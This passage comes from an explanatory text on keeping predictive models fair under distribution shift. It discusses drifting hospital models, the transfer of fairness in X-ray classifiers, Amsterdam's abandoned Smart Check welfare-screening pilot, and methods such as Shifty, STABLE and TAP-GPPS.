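Davis and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. Their table of starting gaps has nine measures, which, across three outcomes and two pairs of groups, makes 54 gaps that could drift. If none had a real trend, about half of such studies would produce a false positive. They report about ten significant trends, so most are unlikely to be due to chance. The ten are not independent, though, because accuracy and the false positive rate are almost the same measure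 when an outcome is rare.

Sample size is a bigger problem for the quarterly figures. Each quarter has about 3,700 operations on women, with fewer than 90 cases of pneumonia among them, so an estimate of the model's true positive rate for women in a single quarter is very imprecise. Even on the 2013 test data, the 95% interval for the 17.9-point gap ran from 1.4 to 34.4 points. There were also too few patients of other races to include in the comparison.

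### Updating a model that has drifted

Hospitals often respond to drift by updating the model, and Davis and colleagues tested whether updating also keeps the model fair. They monitored each model's calibration for the whole population and recalibrated the model when its calibration got worse. Recalibration adjusts predicted risks to match recent outcomes without retraining the model. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

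| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Grew | Stayed near its original size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Grew | Grew about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Grew | Still grew, though both groups' accuracy improved |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Shrank | Stayed about the same, so it ended up larger than without updates |

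In the last row, updating the model made it less fair than leaving it alone would have. Men had 91% of the operations, so an update that improves calibration for the whole population mostly fits the model to men. Calibration improved more for men than for women, which stopped the gap from shrinking. The gap would have been smaller without the update, but predictions for men would have kept getting worse.

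Updating can also reduce one type of error while increasing another. The readmission model regained its accuracy, but its TPR fell below the original level. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Recalibration probably lowered the predicted risks, so fewer patients exceeded the fixed cutoff of 8.8%. That would mean fewer false alarms but more missed readmissions.

These tests used historical records, and no doctor acted on the predictions. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that most studies of drift use research data of this kind. They also describe a live model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had the predicted outcome. The hospital then extended the model to a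 much broader group of patients, and the figure fell to one in 136. Among the original kind of patients, it was still one in 22. The paper does not break these figures down by demographic group, but they show that a hospital can cause a large, sudden shift just by using a model on more people.

### Choosing a model that will stay fair elsewhere

A hospital buying a model usually has several to choose from, and it might pick the one with the smallest fairness gap on the developer's data. To test this approach, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks and groups defined by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to reduce gaps between groups. These methods often worked well on the original data but did not guarantee that the gaps would stay within any particular limit.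 They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

The study measured fairness as a gap in missed diagnoses between groups, which corresponds to equal opportunity. If only the base rates of disease had differed between the datasets, these gaps would have stayed the same. The base rates did differ, with 40% of X-rays showing no disease in MIMIC-CXR and 10% in CheXpert. But the gaps changed too, which suggests that the images of ill or healthy patients also differed.

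Models that were more accurate on the original data were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' fairness gaps on the original and new data for 16 combinations of task and group. It was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three. In the other eight, fairness on the original data was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs in patients grouped by age, so choosing the model that was fairest on the original data would have worked very well in that case.

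The negative correlations are less certain than they look. The example that Yang and colleagues highlight, for collapsed lungs and groups defined by race and sex, has a correlation of −0.50 and a p-value of 0.0044, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0031 for 16 combinations. The results support the claim that fairness on the original data doesn't reliably predict fairness elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that the fairest models on the original data tend to be the least fair elsewhere. Race was also available in only one of the five other collections, so the results for race depend on a single transfer from Boston to Stanford.

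Deep learning models often encode a patient's age, sex or race in their internal representation of an X-ray, even if their only task is to detect disease. Yang and colleagues measured this by training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from that representation. They compared only models whose performance on the original data was close to that of the best ordinary model. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and group, selecting the models that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on new data, on average, than selecting the models with the smallest gaps on the original data.

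The most successful training method worked on the same principle. It trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main model's internal representation, and penalizes the main model when the predictions are correct. When Yang and colleagues picked each method's model with the smallest gap on the original data, this one had the smallest average gap on new data. So some attempts to make a model fairer on the original data also make it fairer on new data, even though the size of the original gap is a poor guide to the size of the new one.

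The paper gives p-values as small as $10^{-117}$ for these comparisons, which greatly overstate the evidence. A rank test comparing two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value below about $10^{-24}$. The published values must come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of those results, and more resamples would make them smaller without adding information. The 42 combinations also share the same few datasets, so it's unclear how well the advice would work for other hospitals or other kinds of image.

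Newer and larger models still have performance gaps between demographic groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a chest X-ray model designed to diagnose many diseases, including ones it had not been trained to recognize, on five public datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were larger than those of radiologists. The study did not test whether fairness transfers, because nobody had first shown that the model was fair on another population.

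Removing demographic information can also make predictions worse. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignores it will predict that risk less accurately. Among the models Yang and colleagues tested for recognizing X-rays without disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between demographic groups had larger gaps in calibration. A hospital that uses a model's probabilities to decide who needs treatment first might reasonably choose a different model from a hospital that uses only yes-or-no answers.

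## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing a model to screen welfare applications. The city found that the model was biased against migrants and corrected the bias. When it tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the model was biased against non-migrants instead. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

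### How the model worked

Caseworkers normally decided which applications looked suspicious enough to send to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworker's first look, reduce the number of investigations, and increase the share that ended in rejection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

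Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The features did not include gender, nationality or age, though the developers knew that other features might be correlated with them. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

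The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they had the selective-labels problem. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk in ordinary applications. Suppose half of the applications in the training data are worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an application is one of them. If the true share in ordinary use is 7% and only the base rate differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. A cutoff of 0.56 would have to rise to about 0.94 to still correspond to a 56% chance.

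### The false positive share

The city chose to equalize the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. With $p$ as the base rate, here the share of applications worth investigating,

$$\text{false positive share}=\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{everyone in the group}}=(1-p)\times\mathrm{FPR}.$$

In the first section's table of patients, both groups have an FPR of 20%, but the false positive share is 10% in group A and 16% in group B because a larger proportion of group B is healthy. The table therefore satisfies equalized odds but not the city's criterion. Base-rate shift doesn't change the FPR, so a group's false positive share changes whenever its $p$ does. If two groups start with equal shares, the shares stay equal only if the proportion of people with nothing to find changes by the same factor in both.

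The city chose this criterion to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected equal false discovery rates (the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus PPV) because it thought they concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the FPR because it requires outcomes only for flagged applications, while the FPR also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

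Lighthouse published these rates for the first version of the model. The base rates in the last row follow from the formula.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| FPR | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |

With these base rates, even if false positive shares were equal, among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants would be about 31% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. Someone who cares how the model treats each innocent person could reasonably object.

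### The first model and its correction

Before any live use, the city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

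The city corrected only the bias by nationality. It reweighted the training data, much as in the first section's example:

| Label in the training data | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | Weight raised | Weight lowered |
| Not worth investigating | Weight lowered | Weight raised |

Reweighting doesn't guarantee a gap of any particular size, so the city had to retrain the model and measure the result. After retraining, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap between men and women remained.

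Other measures got worse after reweighting. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, which Lighthouse attributes to a mathematical conflict between the criteria. The table suggests a more specific reason, which is that flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. A model that flags fewer non-Dutch applicants will probably drop the doubtful cases first, making the remaining flags right even more often. Full-time parents were also more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later said its own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

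### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, though it started in April according to the city's documents. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The bias was the reverse of the first model's in most of the comparisons Lighthouse examined.

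Lighthouse reports that the model also led to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to find applications that deserved one. The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts also differ on whether a comparison was possible. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, but according to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison impossible.

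### Could the reversal have been chance?

With only 1,600 applications, the gap could have been due to chance. Neither of the journalists' accounts gives the pilot's counts by group, although Lighthouse released the underlying totals separately. This example assumes 800 men and 800 women. The p-value below is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model's underlying false positive shares were equal for men and women.

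| Wrongly flagged men | Wrongly flagged women | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (5%) | 49 | 0.33 |
| 80 (10%) | 98 | 0.15 |
| 160 (20%) | 195 | 0.035 |

A 22% difference between groups of this size is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men. The old process flagged about 7% of people and was wrong about more than half of those it investigated, which suggests a false positive share of around 4%. Smart Check flagged more people, but it's unclear how many more. If its false positive rates had stayed as high as the first model's, the false positive share would have been above 20%, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

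The change since the pre-pilot, from 14% more men to 22% more women, is larger than the final gap. If the pre-pilot had been as large as the pilot and the shares were around 10%, the p-value for that change would be about 0.10. Unequal group sizes would weaken any of these tests. Lighthouse also asked for results on eight demographic divisions. If the model treated all the groups equally and the eight comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one gap passing the 5% threshold by luck. The published figures are therefore consistent with both a real reversal and chance variation in the sample.

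### Other explanations

A change in the population is an obvious possible explanation, although a change in base rates alone would probably have moved the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the opposite direction. The rates in Lighthouse's table probably come from the pre-pilot, since 17.68% is about 30% more than 13.70%. If so, about half of the pre-pilot applications were worth investigating, so the sample on which the corrected model looked fair resembled the training data more than it resembled an ordinary stream of applications.

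Suppose reweighting equalized the false positive shares at those base rates, and the base rate then fell to 7% in both groups. With unchanged FPRs, non-Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged 31% more often than Dutch ones. Dutch applicants would be wrongly flagged more often only if the base rates were far apart. For example, if 10% of Dutch applications were worth investigating, more than 32% of non-Dutch ones would have to be. A population change could still have caused the reversal, but probably only if it changed the features of applicants whose applications weren't worth investigating, not just their number.

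Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people and would be easy to fix, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain. A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, though not necessarily by the same proportion, because the groups may have had different numbers of people just above the threshold of 0.56. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a similar dependence for reweighting, which raised the share of missed cases in groups with higher base rates by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on how many of a group's true cases were close to the threshold. The study measured missed cases, not wrongful flags, but it shows why a correction that works on one set of applications may be too weak or too strong on another.

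Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal, because the corrected model had nearly equal shares by nationality in the pre-pilot and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Something else must have differed between the pre-pilot and the pilot, even if only by chance. De Zwart's criticism, described below, is that correcting for nationality does not guarantee fairness for other groups, which is a separate weakness.

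Subjective labels may also have contributed, because a flag counts as wrong only when a person judges that the application didn't need investigating. Experts made that judgement with nothing at stake for the applicant in the pre-pilot, whereas in the pilot it was part of a real case. The groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot, women and Dutch nationals, were also the ones caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This may be a coincidence, but it could also have happened because staff were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them.

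Nobody has established the cause, and the surviving records make it hard to establish. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Without that split, it is difficult to confirm that the test records played no part in training. The results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall pattern was the same.

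### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had taken the results after reweighting as permission to continue. Afterwards he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. More applications would have helped distinguish a real gap from chance, but more people would have been selected for investigation by a model that might be treating them unequally.

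Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was a mistake whatever the tests showed. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave other biases in place, such as bias against migrant women. If a model wrongly flags 10% of Western men and women, 5% of non-Western men and 15% of non-Western women, the overall rate is 10% for both nationality groups when each has as many men as women. He also questioned whether a city may use its citizens' past behaviour to judge their future behaviour. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

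In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some features in response, including age, and continued the project.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this was "a bit like no decision", because applications went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center story. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register,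 last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the claim, written before the pilot results, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

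## Guarantees for shifts that can be described in advance

The Amsterdam pilot ended without agreement on what had changed since the pre-pilot. Other shifts are easier to describe, and if a developer can do so before deployment, the fairness test can account for them. A hospital might know that its new branch will treat as many women as men, or might already have the new patients' records but not their diagnoses. With such information, a developer can aim for Property B, a guarantee about the deployment population, whereas an ordinary Seldonian test offers only Property A. These methods all assume that some part of the population stays the same, and the guarantee can fail if that part changes.

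### Known subgroup shares

Shifty, by Giguere and colleagues, is a Seldonian algorithm whose final test applies to the deployment population. The user picks an attribute whose mix will change, such as sex or age group, and states each subgroup's share of the deployment population. The training data must record this attribute and include people from every subgroup in that population. Shifty assumes the shift is purely demographic, with no changes within any subgroup.

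Suppose a model may flag at most 20% of healthy patients. It flags 15% of healthy men and 30% of healthy women, and illness is equally common in both sexes.

| | Men | Women | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.30 | |
| Share in training | 67% | 33% | 0.1995 |
| Share in deployment | 50% | 50% | 0.225 |
| Importance weight | 0.746 | 1.515 | |

With enough data, an ordinary Seldonian test would pass this model, because its FPR in training is just under the limit. Shifty instead counts each healthy man in the test data as 0.746 people and each healthy woman as 1.515. The weighted FPR on these old records is 0.225, which will also be the hospital's FPR in deployment.

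For the general formula, let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be subgroup $t$'s shares of the training and deployment populations, and let $h_t$ be the proportion of that subgroup who are healthy. The weight for a healthy person in subgroup $t$ is

$$w_t=\frac{q_t}{p_t}\cdot\frac{\sum_s p_s h_s}{\sum_s q_s h_s}.$$

The second fraction appears because the FPR is an average over healthy people only. It equals 1 in the example. If 90% of men and 60% of women were healthy, it would be 1.07, and both weights would be 7% larger.

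The rest of the algorithm works like the earlier Seldonian test. Shifty uses one part of the training data to choose a candidate that is likely to pass the weighted test. It then weights the people in the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on $g'$, the unfairness in deployment.

The weighted test needs more data. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of the observations, and a flagged woman now counts as 1.515 instead of 1, so the test needs 2.3 times as many healthy patients. In the earlier example, a model with an observed FPR of 17% needed 1,665 healthy patients to pass. A model with a weighted FPR of 17% would need about 3,800. If the hospital expected 90% of its new patients to be women, the largest weight would be 2.73 and the test would need about 12,400.

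### Shares known only within a range

A hospital can rarely state next year's mix of patients exactly. Shifty also accepts an interval for each subgroup's share, such as 30% to 50% for women. It searches for the permitted mix that gives the highest upper bound and uses that bound in the test. In the example, the overall FPR is $0.15+0.15q$, where $q$ is the share of women, so the model exceeds the limit when women make up more than a third of patients. An interval of 30% to 50% includes such mixes, so Shifty should reject the model.

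Searching over many mixes, unlike testing many models, doesn't use up the 5% allowance. Only one mix will occur, and the bound for that mix fails at most 5% of the time. The largest bound is at least as high, so it can't fail more often. But with several subgroups and a limit on the gap between protected groups, no simple rule locates the worst mix, so Shifty has to use numerical optimization. If the search misses the worst mix, the test may pass a model it should reject.

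Wide intervals make the constraint much stricter. If the share of women could be anything from 0% to 100%, the model would have to keep its false positive rate below 20% for men and women separately.

### Shifty's results and costs

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the UCI Adult census data. They required fairness between racial groups and then changed the proportions of men and women. They set the tolerated failure rate at 5% ($\delta=0.05$) and ran 25 trials per setting. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms produced models that were fair before the shift but often unfair after it, while Shifty's failure rate stayed below the tolerated level.

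Twenty-five trials are too few to measure a 5% failure rate precisely, since the true rate could be as high as 11% even if no trial fails. The evidence for Shifty therefore comes more from the pattern across settings than from any one of them. The researchers also created the shift by changing only the mix of men and women, so Shifty's main assumption was guaranteed to hold.

The experiments used Student's t-test instead of Hoeffding's inequality, which makes the 95% guarantee approximate. Weighting can make the approximation worse, because a few people with large weights can dominate the average. Shifty also needs more training data than an ordinary Seldonian algorithm before it returns a model, and it returns "No Solution Found" more often.

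In newer tests by Taturyan and colleagues on the Adult and COMPAS data, Shifty returned no model in up to five of ten runs at a given fairness limit. The models it did return were up to 30 percentage points less accurate than an unconstrained model on Adult, and their accuracy on COMPAS stayed close to 50%. Computing time is a smaller problem. One fit on the Adult data took about three minutes, and Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, used 80 hours of computing to rerun the original experiments with Adult and the Brazilian student data.

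### Unknown shares of the protected groups

Taturyan and colleagues ran these comparisons to evaluate their own method, STABLE, which covers changes in the protected groups' shares of the population when the developer doesn't know the new shares. Such a change doesn't affect the difference between two groups' selection rates, but it can move the overall rate. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall rate can be anywhere between those figures, depending on the groups' sizes.

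STABLE limits both the gap and the drift in the overall rate. It trains 30 models, each on data weighted to imitate a different mix of groups. It then searches for the lowest-loss combination of these models that keeps the overall selection rate close to a chosen target across the range of mixes. The proof covers every mix in that range at once. If each group's share can be between 5% and 95% and the limit on the gap is 1 point, the overall rate stays within about 0.7 points of the target, plus an allowance for sampling error.

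Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on 80,000 Californians and applied them to 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. They set a limit of 1 point on the demographic parity gap and took the target from the unconstrained model's average prediction in training.

| Method | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
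| Fairlearn's method | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Only Shifty's average gap was within the limit, but its selection rate was 40 points from the target in at least one state. Together with the low accuracy, this suggests that the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Such a model has almost no gap, and its predictions vary so little that it easily passes a statistical test. The shift can't explain much of the low accuracy, because changes in the protected groups' shares don't affect the parity gap. The low accuracy probably comes from requiring high confidence that the gap is within a limit as tight as 1 point.

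STABLE stayed closest to the target rate and was the most accurate, but its average gap was five times the limit. Its proof assumes that people within each racial group have the same features and outcomes everywhere, and Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the states don't fit this assumption exactly.

### If people within a subgroup change

Shifty depends on the same kind of assumption. In the example, suppose something other than the patient mix raises the FPR among healthy women from 30% to 40%. Shifty's estimate for a half-and-half mix would still be 22.5%, but the true rate would be 27.5%.

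A developer can check the subgroup shares, sometimes before deployment, using a census or a list of registered patients. With the new patients' records, the developer can also compare features within each subgroup. But nobody can confirm that outcomes within the subgroups are unchanged until some outcomes are known. Using narrower subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and district together, makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer people in each subgroup, which can mean larger weights and more refusals.

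### Estimating new base rates

A hospital has its new patients' features long before it knows all their outcomes. TAP-GPPS, a method by Asiaee and Aryan, uses these unlabelled records to restore demographic parity after a base-rate shift. The user must know each person's group but not the new base rates.

The first step is to estimate them. Base-rate shift leaves each group's TPR and FPR unchanged, and the selection rate is a straight line in the base rate $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

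$$p=\frac{\text{selection rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

If the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, and now flags 50% of group B, then group B's base rate is $0.30/0.60$, or 50%. A weak model gives a much less reliable estimate. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40%, a 1-point error in the selection rate becomes a 10-point error in the base rate. Asiaee and Aryan also use a second method, which starts from the old base rate, adjusts everyone's score to it, takes the average adjusted score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

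The next step is to correct the scores. If a score is a well-calibrated probability, its odds change by the same factor as the group's odds of illness. When group B's base rate rises from 30% to 50%, its odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33. A group B patient's score of 40% then becomes 61%.

Finally, the method tries a series of selection rates. For each one, it finds the cutoff that selects that share of each group, then estimates the error from the old TPR and FPR and the new base rates. It keeps the selection rate with the lowest estimated error.

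On the Adult data, with men and women as the groups, Asiaee and Aryan resampled people to create three base-rate shifts.

| New base rates | Accuracy, unadjusted model | Parity gap, unadjusted model | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS | Parity gap, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 85.5% | 14.9 points | 85.0% | 0.4 points |
| 15% and 40% | 84.6% | 18.9 points | 82.1% | 1.3 points |
| 8% and 45% | not reported | 21.6 points | 80.6% | 0.6 points |

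The adjustment reduced accuracy slightly when the groups' base rates were similar and more when they were far apart. The unadjusted model had no demographic parity constraint, so its large gaps don't show that a guarantee failed. A more informative comparison would have set cutoffs for parity on the training population and kept them after the shift.

Restoring parity had other effects in the synthetic data, where the base rates were 30% and 50% in training and swapped in deployment.

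| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 82.7% | 10.6 | 2.9 | 14.4 |
| New cutoffs, uncorrected scores | 81.0% | 2.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| TAP-GPPS | 81.0% | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.9 |

Gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized-odds gap is the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. The base-rate shift had left equalized odds almost intact, but TAP-GPPS made the equalized-odds gap five times larger. With such different base rates, an informative model can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, so the method makes sense only if demographic parity matters more than equal error rates.

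Correcting the scores barely affected the parity gap, which was 2.0 points with the correction and 2.3 without it. The correction changes the scores within each group but keeps people in the same order, so if the hospital flags the top 40% of each group, it will flag the same people either way. The correction matters mainly for estimating errors and choosing how many people to select.

### What survives if the shift was something else

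A developer can reset cutoffs for demographic parity after any kind of shift, because counting the people a model selects in each group requires only their features and group membership. If TAP-GPPS's assumption of a base-rate shift is wrong, its selection rates will still be nearly equal in the population that supplied the unlabelled records. However, its accuracy estimates may be inaccurate, and it may set a poor selection rate. The developer will also need to reset the cutoffs when the population changes again.

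On synthetic data, about 500 unlabelled records per group were enough to bring the parity gap below 5 points. Asiaee and Aryan also prove a bound on the error in the estimated gap. This bound shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, but they don't give the values of its constants, so a hospital couldn't use it to certify a particular limit. TAP-GPPS also has no output equivalent to "No Solution Found" when the estimates are too uncertain.

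Unlabelled records allow a partial check of the base-rate assumption. Suppose the model above has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% at a stricter cutoff. If the true base rate is 50%, this cutoff should flag 35% of group B. If it flags only 25%, the formula gives a base rate of 30%, which contradicts the first estimate of 50%. A base-rate shift alone can't explain both figures, unless the samples are small enough for the difference to be due to chance.

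The check can't detect changes that affect only the outcomes. In the earlier screening example, group B's recorded base rate rose from 20% to 32%, but the share of the group that the model flagged stayed at 32%. The formula would still give a base rate of 20% at every cutoff, so the hospital would believe that nothing had changed, even though the TPR had fallen to 65%.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

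Under covariate shift, the developer can use unlabelled deployment records to weight the old, labelled ones. For a person in group $G$ with features $x$, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(x\mid G)}{P_{\text{train}}(x\mid G)}.$$

In the earlier example, the share of group B's patients with unusual symptoms rose from 20% to 50%. The model caught 90% of illness in patients with typical symptoms and 40% in those with unusual ones. Each old record with unusual symptoms gets a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and each one with typical symptoms gets $0.5/0.8=0.625$. The weighted TPR on the old records is then

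$$0.8\times 0.625\times 0.9+0.2\times 2.5\times 0.4=0.65,$$

which is the true rate after the shift. The developer found it without any new diagnoses and could now retrain the model with a fairness constraint on the weighted data. If the weights were exact, a Seldonian test on those data could also give a high-confidence guarantee.

Patients have too many features for developers to count the records with each combination. They can instead train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and convert its output into weights, as Schrouff and colleagues did in their test for shifts. Errors in those weights carry over into the fairness estimates, and a confidence bound that treats the weights as exact doesn't account for those errors.

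Even exact weights help little when the populations barely overlap. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, roughly the number of unweighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. The table assumes 1,000 old records from group B and that half the group's patients have unusual symptoms in deployment.

| Unusual symptoms in training | Weight of such a record | Effective sample size |
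|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0% | undefined | none |

In the third row, ten patients represent half of the new population, so one unusual case among them could change the estimated TPR by several points. In the last row, the training data contain nothing that weighting could use. Poor overlap can also occur in large datasets, as it did between the general and cardiac units in the Boston intensive-care data.

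*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, by Rezaei and colleagues, deals with poor overlap by making the model's predictions less confident. The method chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across all patterns of outcomes consistent with selected statistics of the training data, while enforcing fairness on the deployment records. Where the training data include few people like those in deployment, the predictions move towards 50%. This prevents a handful of heavily weighted patients from determining the result, but it can't establish how often the new patients are ill, so the fairness constraint has to rely on estimated outcomes. The method also doesn't provide a high-confidence guarantee.

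### One set of records, two explanations

A developer can check in advance how much the populations overlap, but can't confirm from unlabelled records that people with the same features still have the same risk. The developer may also be unable to tell from those records whether to correct for covariate shift or base-rate shift.

In the first section's pneumonia example, 90% of people with the disease cough, and so do 10% of people without it. This means 10.8% of all patients cough when the base rate is 1%. Suppose the share who cough rises to 18%.

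| | If base-rate shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often ill and healthy people cough | The risk for people who cough and people who don't |
| Chance that a coughing patient is ill | 50% | 8% |
| New base rate | 10% | 1.6% |

Both explanations fit the new records perfectly. A hospital that chose the wrong one would misestimate both the base rate and the risk for a coughing patient by a factor of six. If the rise affected only one group, the hospital would also misjudge the fairness gap. A few diagnoses from the new patients would be enough to show which explanation is right here, because the predicted risks differ so much. Without those diagnoses, the hospital has to rely on medical knowledge, such as whether pneumonia or just harmless coughs are spreading.

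### Choosing features with a causal graph

Reweighting requires records from the deployment population. Singh and colleagues propose a method that developers can use before these records exist. The developer starts with a causal graph showing which parts of the population might change, then trains only on features whose relationship to the outcome should stay the same.

They call a set of features $F$ a separating set if

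$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S \mid F,$$

where $S$ is again the setting the data came from. Once a doctor knows the features in $F$, knowing the setting gives no further information about whether the patient is ill. Ordinary covariate shift is the case where all the features together have this property. A smaller set can have it even when the full set doesn't.

In their flu example, the features are age, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Suppose patients at one site take their own temperature and get readings that are half a degree too low. A reading of 38°C is then stronger evidence of flu at that site than at a clinic with accurate thermometers. So if the model uses temperature, the probability of flu given its features depends on the site. Age alone is a separating set, and so is age together with exposure.

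A separating set works for shifts of any size, provided the graph is correct. Earlier research that Singh and colleagues build on showed that the best predictor from such a set has the lowest possible worst-case squared error across all populations where those features carry the same risk. However, the model can't use temperature, a strong symptom of flu, even at sites where the readings are accurate.

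Even when risks are stable, the developer has to train the model with a fairness constraint to make it fair. That constraint transfers only if the chosen features meet the earlier condition. Age and exposure meet the condition for equalized odds, so the developer can use an ordinary fairness method on data from one site.

These guarantees can fail if the graph is wrong. Suppose one site tests everyone for flu, while another tests only people who feel very ill. The site then directly affects who has a recorded case of flu, but the graph has no arrow from site to recorded flu. People of the same age and exposure will have different recorded rates at the two sites, and neither the accuracy nor the fairness estimates will carry over. The mistake could not be detected from the first site's training data.

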